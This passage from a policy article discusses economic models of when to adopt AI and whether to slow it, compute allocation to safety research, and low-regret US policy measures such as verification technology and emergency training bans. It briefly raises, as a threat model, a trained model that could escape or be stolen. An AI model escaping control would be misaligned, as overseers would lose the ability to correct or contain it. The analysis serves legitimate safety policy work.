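| Quiet years so far | Chance that misuse is possible | Chance of disaster in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10% |
| 1 | 11% | 5.6% |
| 2 | 6% | 2.9% |

An industry should adopt the technology once the yearly chance of disaster, multiplied by the damage, is less than the yearly benefit. If the damage would be five times the yearly benefit, the industry should adopt the technology immediately. If it would be 15 times the benefit, the industry should wait for one year without a disaster, and if it would be 30 times, for two years. A regulator would therefore allow AI in customer service long before allowing it to run a power grid.

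Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster growth in a technology's productivity can be a reason to adopt it more slowly if the possible damage is large and grows with productivity. A disaster would then do harm far into the future, but waiting would mean losing only the gains of the next few years.

Other assumptions favour faster adoption. Gan notes that in work by the economist Joshua Gans, society learns about the risks by using the technology, so adopting it faster is generally better. Which assumptions fit depends on the harm. A hospital can use a small trial to find out whether an AI gives bad medical advice, and end the trial if it does. But training a model that could escape or be stolen may cause the whole harm at the first attempt.

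A year without a disaster is also less reassuring when the technology keeps changing, because it is evidence about that year's models. If developers release a much more capable model every few months, each release may raise the chance of a disaster back to 10% or higher.

In Gan's model, slowing down carries its own risk. Some of the danger comes from each advance in capability, however long it takes, and the rest comes from each month spent with AI that is already dangerous. A slowdown adds more of those months, so it helps only if safety research reduces the danger quickly enough to make up for them. In Gan's main example, developing AI at full speed leads to a catastrophe 75% of the time. Moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers this to 51% without delaying any capability. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service.

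Gan chose the 75% to match the AI Futures Project's example, and nobody has measured how much a given amount of compute improves safety. The result is still useful for a government that cannot slow its companies down, because it suggests that how those companies use their chips may matter as much as the date.

### Measures that are worth taking either way

The Institute for Progress, the think tank that compared American and Chinese training compute, looks for policies that would be sensible even if the early forecasts are wrong. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are unsure whether the benefits of slowing AI outweigh the drawbacks. But they argue that without preparation, their preferred way of doing it will be impossible if it turns out to be necessary. They propose that a measure should meet five conditions:

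- It targets only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
- It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speeds it up.
- It costs little, or has clear benefits, even if automated AI research never becomes a danger.
- It does not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
- It does not create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

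The 23 proposed measures cover seven areas. The government would get more information about automated research, build expertise, and plan how to manage the risks. It would pay for technology that lets rivals verify an agreement and for defences against disruption caused by AI. It would also try to extend America's lead over China while preparing for talks with it.

If a slowdown became necessary, the government would first define a threshold at which automated research is likely to pose severe risks. It would then give any company that passed the threshold incentives to move resources from the most dangerous research to safety work or wider use of existing AI. This plan resembles the AI Futures Project's rules on how companies divide their compute, except that it would take effect only at the threshold.

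Some of the seven areas fit the conditions better than others. Research on verification is cheap, takes years and is useful for almost any agreement, so starting early has little downside. Extending the lead over China is more doubtful as a low-regret measure. It could give the United States more time and a stronger negotiating position, but measures that hold China back could also make its government less willing to negotiate.

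Preparation can reduce the chance of being late much more than a short slowdown can. If having the inspectors, the equipment and a draft text ready cuts a measure's lead time from three years to one, the chance of being late in Halstead's August forecast falls from 60% to about 30%. Postponing the milestone by two months reduces it by only about two percentage points. If the November forecasts are right, however, even one year is probably too long. A government that takes them seriously also needs a power it can use within weeks, such as a temporary ban on training more capable models, with a fixed end date in case the forecasts are wrong.
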